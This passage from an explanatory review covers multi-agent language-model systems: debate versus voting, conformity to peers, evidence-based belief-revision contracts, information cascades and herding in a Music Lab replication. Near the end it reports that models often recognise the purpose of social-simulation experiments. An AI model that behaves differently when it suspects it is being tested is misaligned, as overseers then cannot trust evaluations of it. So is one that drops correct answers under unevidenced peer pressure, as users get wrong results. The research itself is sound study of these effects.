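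Systems that can search for information have since become much stronger. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI entries finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

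Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, warns that such tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. The results also cover only ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* say AI forecasters are probably still behind the best people on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

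The Hindustan Times reports that one technique behind the best forecasting systems is to have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. But these systems also use specialist data and can practise on past questions, so their tournament rankings don't show how much they gain from combining models.

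## Repeated debate among copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers and can change their own before the group votes. This differs from a pooling rule, which combines models' answers without showing any model what the others said. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual debate procedure, which follows work by Du and colleagues from 2023. The agents give their reasoning along with their answers, and after a fixed number of rounds the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

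Researchers commonly run debates among copies of one model, whose first answers can differ because each is a random sample. Early reports were optimistic. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) credits two 2023 debate systems, ChatEval and one by Du and colleagues, with better factual grounding and robustness. But a debating group also has several votes, which can beat a single answer even if the agents never communicate.

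### Adding up the other agents' answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the debate from the effect of the vote. In their model, each agent keeps a positive number, or count, for every possible answer, and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Reading a response adds 1 to the count for that answer. This is the arithmetic of the Beta prior for a coin, extended to any number of outcomes, and statisticians call the extended version a Dirichlet distribution. If an agent has counts $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, answer 1 is correct, and $c_1$ of the $n$ responses it reads are correct, its new credence in the correct answer is

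$$p' = \frac{\alpha_1 + c_1}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K + n}$$

Suppose an agent has a count of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its credence in the correct answer is 2/3. It reads the answers of three peers, each independently right with probability 2/3.

| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 0.33 |
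| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 0.83 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 2/3, the same as the agent's starting value. This also follows more directly from the expected counts, which are (4, 2) because two of the three peers are right on average. Correlated errors among the peers would not change the result, because it depends only on the average number of correct answers.

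Choi and colleagues prove that the credence is a martingale whenever

$$\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} p_j = p_i$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers agent $i$ reads. In words, an agent's credence in the correct answer must equal the average credence of the agents it reads. Copies that start with the same counts and all read the same responses, including their own, meet this condition in every round because their counts stay identical. An agent with better-informed peers doesn't meet it. If the agent has counts (1, 1) and its three peers are right 80% of the time, its expected credence rises from 0.50 to 0.68. For groups of unequal agents, Choi and colleagues define a measure of "collective intelligence" and show that it too is a martingale.

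This is a stronger claim than the martingale property of a Bayesian agent, because here even an observer who knows the truth expects no rise in credence in the correct answer. The agents use Bayes' rule to estimate how often agents give each answer, and in the model an answer never counts as evidence of what is correct. An agent that knew its peers were independently right two-thirds of the time would double its odds on an answer for each peer that gave it. Its expected credence in the correct answer would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

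Adding up answers can make the final vote less accurate. If three agents with counts (2, 1) vote immediately, the majority is right 74.1% of the time. If each first adds all three answers to its counts and then votes, the majority is right 72.4% of the time. The agents are as accurate on average as before, but their errors are now correlated because they have all added the same answers to their counts.

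### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama 3.1-8B on seven benchmarks that covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments about which of two responses is better. These are the average scores when every agent read every response:

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
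|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. A version in which one central agent combined all the responses did even worse, averaging below a single agent for both models.

For Qwen, the advantage of voting over two rounds of debate comes entirely from the arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Debate did better on CommonsenseQA, for example (85.7% to 83.0%), and voting did better on school mathematics. With Llama, voting led by about 2.5 points even without the arithmetic test.

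The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But after five rounds Qwen's score on arithmetic had fallen to 67%, well below the 81% that a single copy averaged. Debate seems to have hurt accuracy in this case, which a model in which agents only count answers doesn't readily explain.

Choi and colleagues found much the same with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On school mathematics, voting scored 94.3% and debate scored at most 94.0%. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate on medical questions, where it reached 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting.

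They also modified debate to try to make accuracy rise over the rounds instead of staying flat. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds to 83%, but it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Two practical versions used the previous round's majority answer as a substitute for the correct one. An agent kept its answer if it matched the majority in the first version, and adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30% in the second. These versions beat ordinary debate, but their best average was 76.3%, slightly below a vote without debate.

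### When discussion could beat a vote

Hu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, also in 2025. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set the two analyses side by side. Hu and colleagues assume that a hidden concept $\theta$, such as a particular understanding of the problem, governs each response. An agent that reads the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ then updates its credence in each concept:

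$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

When each response counts according to its likelihood, one strong response can outweigh several weak ones. Suppose a problem has two equally plausible readings, A and B, and A is correct. Two agents give brief answers that are each 1.5 times as probable under B as under A. A third writes out a derivation that is 10 times as probable under A as under B. B wins a vote by two to one, but the combined odds favour A by 10 to 2.25, which gives a credence of 0.82 in A.

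The analysis requires the responses to be independent given the concept, and it requires a "correct seed", which is at least one first response that fits the true concept better than it fits any other. Having such a response in the pool raises expected accuracy in the next round. The same is true for agents that only count answers, so this result alone doesn't favour debate over voting. In the table of counts, credence is 0.50 when one of the three answers is correct and 0.33 when none is. Hu and colleagues need further conditions to show that debate beats the initial vote.

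A good derivation also has no special effect unless the agents recognize that it is good. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) warns that the number of conflicting responses may influence an agent more than the quality of the correct one. It proposes that each agent write advice for a particular peer, because a peer who sees only a correct solution doesn't learn which step to revise or why.

Confidence is a simpler signal of quality. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep Choi and colleagues' model but have each agent report its confidence from 0 to 10, and they give more weight to more confident answers. They prove that if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, the expected credence in the correct answer rises from round to round. In the example with counts (2, 1), if correct answers add 1.5 to a count and wrong ones add 0.5, the expected credence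 rises from 0.67 to 0.76. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.57.

Language models often report high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train them to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B and reported eight scores for each. Debate with stated confidence beat a majority vote in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, and the average difference over all 16 was 1.9 points.

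Some of that gain may come from the training rather than from the exchange of confidence, because the agents also learned to choose correct answers and the voting agents don't seem to have been trained to do so. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to choose the best answer from the group's responses without a reward for calibrated confidence. When both kinds of group began with deliberately varied answers, the groups that used confidence scored an average of 1.6 points higher. Llama's two largest gains over voting came on tests that were not part of the training, so they can't be due to memorized questions.

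Zhu and colleagues separately proposed starting debates with varied answers. They sampled ten answers and kept the five with the most distinct answers among them. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. This selection can also turn a correct majority into a minority. If six of the ten samples give the correct answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, only one of the five selected answers is correct. Without confidence or extra training, debates that started this way beat the ordinary vote in 11 of the 16 comparisons.

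Yoa and colleagues use confidence to decide whether to hold a discussion. A "leader" model first answers alone. If it gave every word or symbol in its answer a high enough probability, that answer stands. Otherwise, one peer challenges the leader, then another offers support, and the process stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough.

The method's main advantage is its cost. On 500 mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results were as follows:

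| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader with optional help | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The 0.8-point lead over voting amounts to four problems. On two other mathematics tests with Gemini and all three with GPT-4.1-mini, the method led voting by 0 to 2.2 points. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the peers, because none of the alternatives let an unsure model try again on its own. Yoa and colleagues also prove that their method improves on the leader's accuracy, but the proof assumes that peers do no harm on average when none of them has a good answer.

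### Whether peers correct or mislead

Peers do harm when they talk an agent out of a correct answer, and this can outweigh their help even if wrong agents are easier to move than right ones. Let $a$ be the fraction of agents that are right, $b$ the fraction of wrong agents that become right in a round, and $h$ the fraction of right agents that become wrong. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h$$

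Let $a$ be the share of agents that are right at the start, $b$ the chance that discussion makes a wrong agent right, and $h$ the chance that it makes a right agent wrong. If every agent copies a random peer, then $b = a$ and $h = 1-a$, so the gains and losses cancel, as they do in Choi and colleagues' model. If 70% of the agents are right at the start, $b$ must be more than 2.3 times $h$ for discussion to help.

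*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) analyses data from KAIROS, a test of how models respond to peers. On 3,000 questions, GPT-4o was right 72.4% of the time alone and 67.8% of the time after interacting with peers. It corrected 33% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 19% of its right ones, but it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it lost 411 right answers and gained 273.

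In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. The researchers controlled the peers' answers and gave no reasons for them.

| Model | Right answers abandoned when all six peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all six peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
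| Llama 3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but their baseline exaggerates the difference. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised corrections by 19. In the mixed group, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favoured the correct answer and unanimous right peers had less to add. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly leaves a gap of 11 points, and Qwen shows no gap because it followed the peers almost every time. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which would make those answers harder to correct.

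Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25% of their answers. A fair test of influence therefore has to compare an agent that reads its peers' answers with one that reconsiders without them, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) does. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares the effect of a peer's message with the effect of giving a lone agent the same amount of computation.

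*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents can do better by reconsidering alone than by debating. In one comparison, agents that corrected their own work scored 65.3%, against 62.0% for agents that debated. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning. Sharing reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily stop agents from abandoning correct answers, although the balance between harm and help varied with the subject.

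In Qu and colleagues' experiments, general instructions to think harder did not reliably prevent models from making harmful changes to their answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced these changes only when all the peers were wrong, and asking models to reflect before revising made them less willing to change any answer, even when they should have.

### Requiring evidence for a change of mind

Alqithami proposes to control such changes with a contract that everyone can inspect before the discussion starts. Ordinary software, called a router, stores each agent's credence and determines when it may change. The contract lists the kinds of evidence that permit a change, the exact update for each kind, which rule has priority if several apply, and a fallback for when none does.

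An agent can change its preferred answer only if it has at least one piece of evidence that the router can check, such as a tool's output or a passage from an approved source. The evidence must meet one of the conditions in the contract, and the router then applies the update the contract assigns to that condition. A peer's opinion doesn't qualify, no matter how confident the peer is or how many others agree. The router records which evidence permitted each change.

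In Alqithami's example, an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a news claim is true. A peer writes that everyone agrees the claim is false but offers no evidence. The fallback moves the agent's credence a tenth of the way towards 0.5, to 0.59, so the agent still favours "true". Later, a peer supplies a valid citation that contradicts the claim. The contract gives such a citation a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the credence falls to 0.265.

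With this fallback, messages without evidence still lower an agent's confidence, which is a weakness. Suppose the agent starts at 0.9. A contradicting citation would lower its credence to 0.69, so it would still favour "true". But ten rounds of empty messages would first lower its credence to 0.64, and the same citation would then lower it to 0.31. A persistent peer could therefore change an agent's mind while offering no evidence until the last message. The contract also allows a fallback that leaves the credence unchanged, which avoids the problem.

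The peers' messages on the KAIROS questions contained no valid evidence, so the contract restored GPT-4o's original answers, which were 72.4% accurate. When the model had been asked to reflect after the discussion, restoring those answers blocked 327 harmful changes but also 249 helpful ones.

Alqithami ran a more demanding test with Qwen2.5-7B on 200 scientific claims. The model had to classify each claim as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or lacking sufficient evidence. In some conditions it also received three messages arguing for a particular verdict. When its first answer was "supported" or "contradicted", the messages argued against that answer.

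| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 49.0% |
| Persuasive messages | 23.5% |
| Retrieved scientific passages | 61.5% |
| Passages and messages | 33.5% |
| Passages and messages, with changes allowed if the answer cited a retrieved document | 33.5% |
| Passages and messages, with the contract | 53.0% |

The contract prevented most of the damage from the messages. Requiring only a citation didn't help, because the model could cite a document that didn't support its answer. But the model scored only 4 points higher with the contract than alone, which was not a statistically significant difference, and showing it the passages without the messages worked better than either.

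The weak point was the checker, a separate language model that judged whether a passage supported or contradicted the claim. When it gave a verdict, it was right only half the time. The contract accepted 51 answers based on such evidence, and 20 of them were wrong. A contract can make an agent wait for evidence, but the agent's accuracy then depends on how well the system judges that evidence.

### When each agent holds different evidence

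The debate benchmarks above give every agent the same question and the same information, so discussion can add reasoning but not new facts. When each agent has a different part of the evidence, the agents can all vote for the same wrong answer.

Suppose three agents are choosing between A and B and start out considering them equally likely. All three read a report that is four times as probable if A is correct. Each also has a private item of evidence, independent of the others, that is three times as probable if B is correct. Each agent's odds on B are therefore 3/4, a credence of 0.43, and all three vote for A. If they debate by exchanging only their answers and counting them, each sees only support for A and moves further from B. But the shared report and the three private items together give odds of 27/4 in favour of B, a credence of 0.87.

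The agents could find this by sharing their private items, or by exchanging credences if they corrected for the shared report with Chu and Shen's formula. In other cases, such as the two agents who each know one connector type, the agents have to share the facts themselves.

Alqithami simulated a larger case with 25 simple agents that were not language models. Only 26% of the agents initially favoured the right answer, so a vote would almost certainly have failed. Five agents each held one item of evidence, which had a 20% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. Over eight rounds, agents forwarded every item they had to their neighbours. Agents that updated only on the evidence were right 91.5% of the time by the end. Those that received the same evidence but also absorbed their neighbours' credences were right 81.7% of the time, because the mistaken initial opinions spread along with the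 evidence.

A contract that required at least one or three items in favour of an answer, and a majority of the items received, reached 91.5%, the same accuracy as ordinary updating on the evidence. Requiring all five items to agree reduced accuracy to 51%, because a single misleading item could block a correction. When one random draw made all five items right or all five wrong, even the strictest contract gave no real protection. Accuracy was then about 84% under every rule that used the evidence, even though the items nominally came from five different sources.

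## Agents that see each other's choices

Agents often see what others have chosen but not why, so they can't check the reasons as they could in a debate. For example, a shopping agent may see how many buyers picked each product, and a reviewing agent may see how many earlier reviewers approved a paper. If later agents also see each new choice, the first few choices can determine all the rest.

### How a cascade starts

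In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that this can happen even among perfectly rational agents, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed the same with a different model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple version. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and agents take turns choosing "true" or "false". Each has a private signal, here with an accuracy of 0.7, and sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Each agent cares only about choosing correctly itself. Suppose an agent follows its own signal if it finds the two options equally likely.

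The first agent follows its signal, so later agents can infer that signal from its choice. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first, the second agent makes the same choice. If the two signals disagree, they cancel and the second agent follows its own. Its choice therefore reveals its signal too.

If the first two agents both choose "true", the third agent starts with odds of $(7/3)^2 = 49/9$ in favour of the claim. A signal against the claim would only lower these odds to 7/3, a credence of 0.7, so the third agent chooses "true" whatever its signal. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice and is in the same position. The same is true of every later agent, and the result is called an information cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

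The first two signals are both right with probability 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split only restarts the process, so the probability that the group ends up in the wrong cascade is

$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.155$$

where $q$ is the accuracy of a signal. The group locks onto the wrong choice about 16% of the time, however many agents follow. This is better than the 30% error rate of an agent on its own. But if the agents could see one another's signals, the majority of the first 11 would be wrong only 8% of the time, and the majority of the first 101 almost never. Cascades also start early. The chance that ten agents make their choices without starting one is only about 1.3%.

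The rule for ties makes a considerable difference. If undecided agents toss a coin instead of following their own signals, the wrong cascade occurs about 25% of the time. The second agent may then copy the first even though its own signal disagrees, so two matching choices are weaker evidence, though still enough to start a cascade. The second agent would do just as well by following its own signal, and that would help everyone after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that slight overconfidence has the same benefit, because an agent that overrates its own signal never tosses the coin.

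A cascade of a thousand identical choices may reflect only two signals, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence. A rational observer's credence that the popular choice is correct would then still be 0.84. One published signal against that choice would lower the odds in its favor to 7/3, and the next agent with a contrary signal would follow that signal. Rational agents can therefore escape a wrong cascade quite easily if new evidence becomes public.

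They can do this only because they know that most of the choices were copies. An agent that counted each earlier choice as an independent signal would be almost certain after 20 identical choices, and one published signal would not change its mind. Such agents would enter the same cascades as rational agents but would need much more evidence to leave them.

A slightly better-informed first agent can make the group less accurate. If the first agent's signal has an accuracy of 0.71 and everyone else's has 0.7, a contrary signal no longer cancels out the first agent's choice. Every later agent therefore copies the first, and the group is wrong 29% of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the senior judges' influence on the rest.

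### When choices still carry information

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, give a simple test for whether a choice reveals anything. Let $b$ be the credence that an observer would have after seeing only the earlier choices. The next agent's choice reveals its signal if

$$1-q \le b \le q$$

With $q = 0.7$, agents follow their own signals as long as $b$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. After two matching choices, $b$ is 0.84 or 0.16, so later choices convey no new information. An agent with a signal accuracy of 0.85 would still follow its signal, and its choice would add to what the group knows.

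Whoever supplies the agents' private information can therefore start or prevent a cascade. Arghal and colleagues study a "planner", such as a recommendation system, that can make each agent's signal more or less accurate but can't lie or hide earlier choices. Suppose the planner wants agents to visit a restaurant, whether or not it is good, and the public credence that it is good is 0.65. If signals have accuracy 0.7, the next agent follows its signal, which tells it to stay away with probability 0.44. If the planner lowers the accuracy to 0.6, the signal is too weak to outweigh the public credence, so the agent always goes. Arghal and colleagues prove that a biased planner's best policy sometimes includes making signals less informative. In their simulations with language models as planner and agents, the planner steered opinion roughly as the theory predicts, with deviations that suggest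 non-Bayesian reasoning.

Agents can also avoid cascades by sending more detailed messages. If each one reports its exact credence instead of a choice, the next can work out its signal, so the group keeps learning. Adding just one option may not help, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider agents that estimate a value, which is either 0 or 1, and try to minimize their expected squared error. If the only options are 0 and 1, an agent with one signal of accuracy 0.7 follows it and has an expected squared error of 0.3. If it can also choose 1/2, doing so lowers this to 0.25, whatever its signal. The first agent therefore chooses 1/2, which reveals nothing about its signal, so every later agent does the same. The typical error of the group (the square root of its mean squared error) is then 0.5, compared with about 0.39 when there were only two options. With five evenly spaced options,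 it falls below 0.2. An option such as "unsure" can therefore prevent a group from learning anything, even though it is the best choice for each agent.

If signals can be arbitrarily strong, some agent will eventually receive one that outweighs any number of earlier choices, and the group will settle on the right answer. This may take extremely long, because such strong signals can be very rare.

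### The Music Lab experiment with language models

These results assume that agents correctly work out what earlier choices reveal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do by repeating the Music Lab study, a well-known experiment originally run with people. In the 2006 study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let participants listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, participants in one "independent world" saw no information about others' choices, while those in eight "influence worlds" saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in the influence worlds, and the most popular songs varied from one world to another.

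Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned during training how popular they were. The agents saw only titles and lyrics, without music. Each agent had a persona that consisted of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres, and went through these steps:

1. It read all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one.
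3. Each recommendation added 1 to the song's count before the next agent began.

The team ran 17 worlds for each of 13 models. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, without counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, the agents also saw the counts, but the order was still random. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, they saw the counts and the most recommended songs came first. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents didn't talk to one another, and every agent in a world ran on the same model.

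In this design, a song's popularity could make an agent more likely both to pick it from the list and to recommend it after reading the lyrics.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the recommendations in each influence world diverged from those in the independent world. If song $i$ received a share $p_w(i)$ of the recommendations in world $w$ and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ in the independent world, the divergence is

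$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

They first added 0.5 to every song's count so that no share was zero. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. It would be 1.61, using natural logarithms, if all songs were equally popular in the independent world and a fifth of them split all the recommendations equally in an influence world.

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as humans under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, the average divergence was 1.62 for the eight non-reasoning models and about 0.5 for the five reasoning models. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, whereas Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Google model tested, diverged more than eight times as far.

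The outcomes were also hard to predict. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share between every pair of influence worlds and averaged the differences. Under strong influence, the average difference was 0.024 across the 13 models, compared with 0.003 between random halves of the independent worlds. The average song's share is 1/48, or 0.021, so its success depended heavily on which world it was in. Outcomes were nearly twice as unpredictable for non-reasoning models as for reasoning models, and more than twice as unpredictable as for people. Three reasoning models, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but all 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence.

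General capability, rather than reasoning, may explain the difference. The reasoning models averaged 32 on a general index of model performance, compared with 11 for the others. Across all 13 models, higher scores were associated with less divergence (a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak). This suggests that newer models may herd less, although many other features changed along with the scores.

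To see how much early choices mattered, the team tested which better predicted a song's popularity under strong influence, its popularity in the independent world or its share of the first 30 agents' recommendations.

| Population | Correlation with independent popularity | Correlation between the first 30 agents and later ones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
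| Non-reasoning models (average) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The last column alone is weak evidence of herding, because copies of one model tend to choose the same songs. The first 30 agents' choices would therefore partly predict later choices even if no agent saw any counts. The gap between the two columns is more informative. It is small for GPT-5 but large for Gemma 3 4B, where the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and the ranking bore little relation to the model's independent choices.

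### Whether popularity corrects itself

A misleading early lead matters less if later choices undo it. Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's choices into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely each half's ranking matched the independent ranking. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

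Models such as GPT-5 may have had little to correct, because their popular songs already matched their independent choices fairly well. Other models had plenty of room for improvement and still showed no reliable correction, though they might have corrected themselves in a longer sequence.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed. People listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to sample and decided whether to download them. The agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and decided whether to recommend them. When songs were not sorted by popularity, people saw them in a grid and the agents saw them in a list. Only a new experiment that gave people the same task as the agents could show how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

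People are probably less susceptible than they look. Even in the independent world, they favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models picked almost evenly from all positions. When the list was ordered by popularity, some of the apparent herding among people may therefore have been a preference for songs near the top.

The main pattern held under changes to the procedure. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased the non-reasoning models' average divergence. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence for all 13 models under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the limit on how many options agents can examine, and that developers could weaken the effect by having agents examine more.

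The paper uses "runaway cascade" to mean a lasting departure from independent judgment that depends on early choices and doesn't reliably correct itself. This is looser than the economists' definition of an information cascade, because an agent could still reject a popular song after reading its lyrics. The departure also doesn't measure error, since no song was the correct choice.

### Following a majority when no answer is correct

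*AI Agents Can Coordinate via Majority-Following Beyond Human Scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (*Science Advances*, August 2026), studied groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent saw the choices of all the others, and neither of the two options was correct. The researchers measured how an agent's probability of choosing an option depended on how many others had chosen it. They expressed the strength of this dependence as a number, the "majority force", and compared the group to a magnet.

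In a magnet, each atom acts like a tiny compass needle that tends to line up with the others, while heat disturbs it. In the standard mathematical version, let $m$ be the lead of option A, meaning the fraction of agents that choose A minus the fraction that choose B. An agent then chooses A with probability

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the pull of the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so an agent that sees an even split chooses at random, and one that sees a large majority for A is likely to choose A. After many agents have chosen again, the expected lead is $\tanh(\beta m)$.

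The result depends on whether $\beta$ is greater than 1. Suppose 60% of the group initially choose A, giving it a lead of 0.2. If $\beta = 0.8$, the expected lead shrinks to 0.16, then to 0.13, and eventually disappears. If $\beta = 1.5$, the lead grows until about 93% of the group choose A. A magnet changes in the same way when it cools below a critical temperature and most of its atoms suddenly line up.

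Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, note that De Marzo and colleagues found that agents follow the majority less strongly as groups grow. Once a group is so large that its majority force falls below the critical value, it can settle on one option only by chance. This limit on group size differed between models. The models were already old when the study appeared, so their limits are a poor guide to those of newer models.

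Agreement in these groups is useful for coordination, such as choosing a shared name for a file, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. The same pull towards agreement can do harm when one option is better. Suppose each agent slightly prefers B and would choose A only 45% of the time if it saw an even split. In the magnet model, this preference subtracts 0.1 from $\beta m$. If $\beta = 1.5$ and 62% of the group start with A, the group still moves towards A and settles at about 90%. Most agents then choose an option that they would slightly disfavour without the majority. Hashemi and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by De Marzo and others, in which populations of language models became trapped in states opposed to their own preferences.

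### Reading counts or holding a conversation

Experiments that show agents a tally of each other's choices may exaggerate how much the agents herd. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports that 91% of 576 simulations of social behaviour, drawn from 350 papers, failed at least one of six tests. The tests required agents to have varied profiles, interact, keep memories and be unable to guess the purpose of the experiment. They also required that the prompts avoid steering the agents and that the researchers compare the results with data on real people.

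Steering can produce the behaviour that researchers claim to discover. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. When the auditors removed that instruction, the proportion of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

The auditors also repeated a 2025 herding experiment by Cho, Guntuku and Ungar. In the original, an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had supposedly chosen each answer. In the new version, the agent joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. Agents changed their answers less often in the discussion, and under some conditions the herding disappeared. The odds of a change were 1.54 times as high after reading counts as in the discussion, so an agent that changed its answer 40% of the time after reading counts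 would change it about 30% of the time in a discussion.

This is a good reason not to treat the effect of a tally as a general measure of conformity. The discussion changed several things at once, so it is harder to say why it made a difference. The agents may have responded to the others' arguments, or they may have found it harder to tell what the majority thought. Discussion also doesn't reliably reduce conformity, since agents in debates often abandon correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

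The objection is weaker against the Music Lab repeat, because the agents' own recommendations produced the counts, whereas Cho and colleagues gave each agent a tally written in advance. People in the original Music Lab study also saw counts, as do users of many real recommendation systems. An experiment with counts is the relevant one for a developer whose agents will read counts, whether or not the agents resemble people.

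The models may also have recognised the experiment and behaved as they expected its subjects to behave. Six recent models identified the purpose of the audited simulations 65% of the time. Most of these models failed to recognise the purpose of only 16% of the studies of conformity and peer influence. An earlier pilot for the audit, with older models and fewer papers, found a recognition rate of 51%, which suggests that more capable models are better at spotting experiments. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test for such recognition. If it were the main cause of herding, the more capable models should have herded more in the Music Lab repeat, but they herded less.

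### Predicting the spread from one agent

Predicting how a large group will behave should be easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can put one agent in the same situation hundreds of times and record how often it makes each choice. Baumann and Starnini tested this method on agents that decide whether to share a political post. They call the spread of a post an "information cascade". Economists use that term for cases where choices no longer convey information, but an agent's decision to share a post may still do so.

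In their simulations, each of 1,000 agents saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post. A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, shared it at the start. An agent decided again whether to share the post each time more of the accounts it followed did, and it couldn't undo a share. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had no memory of earlier decisions.

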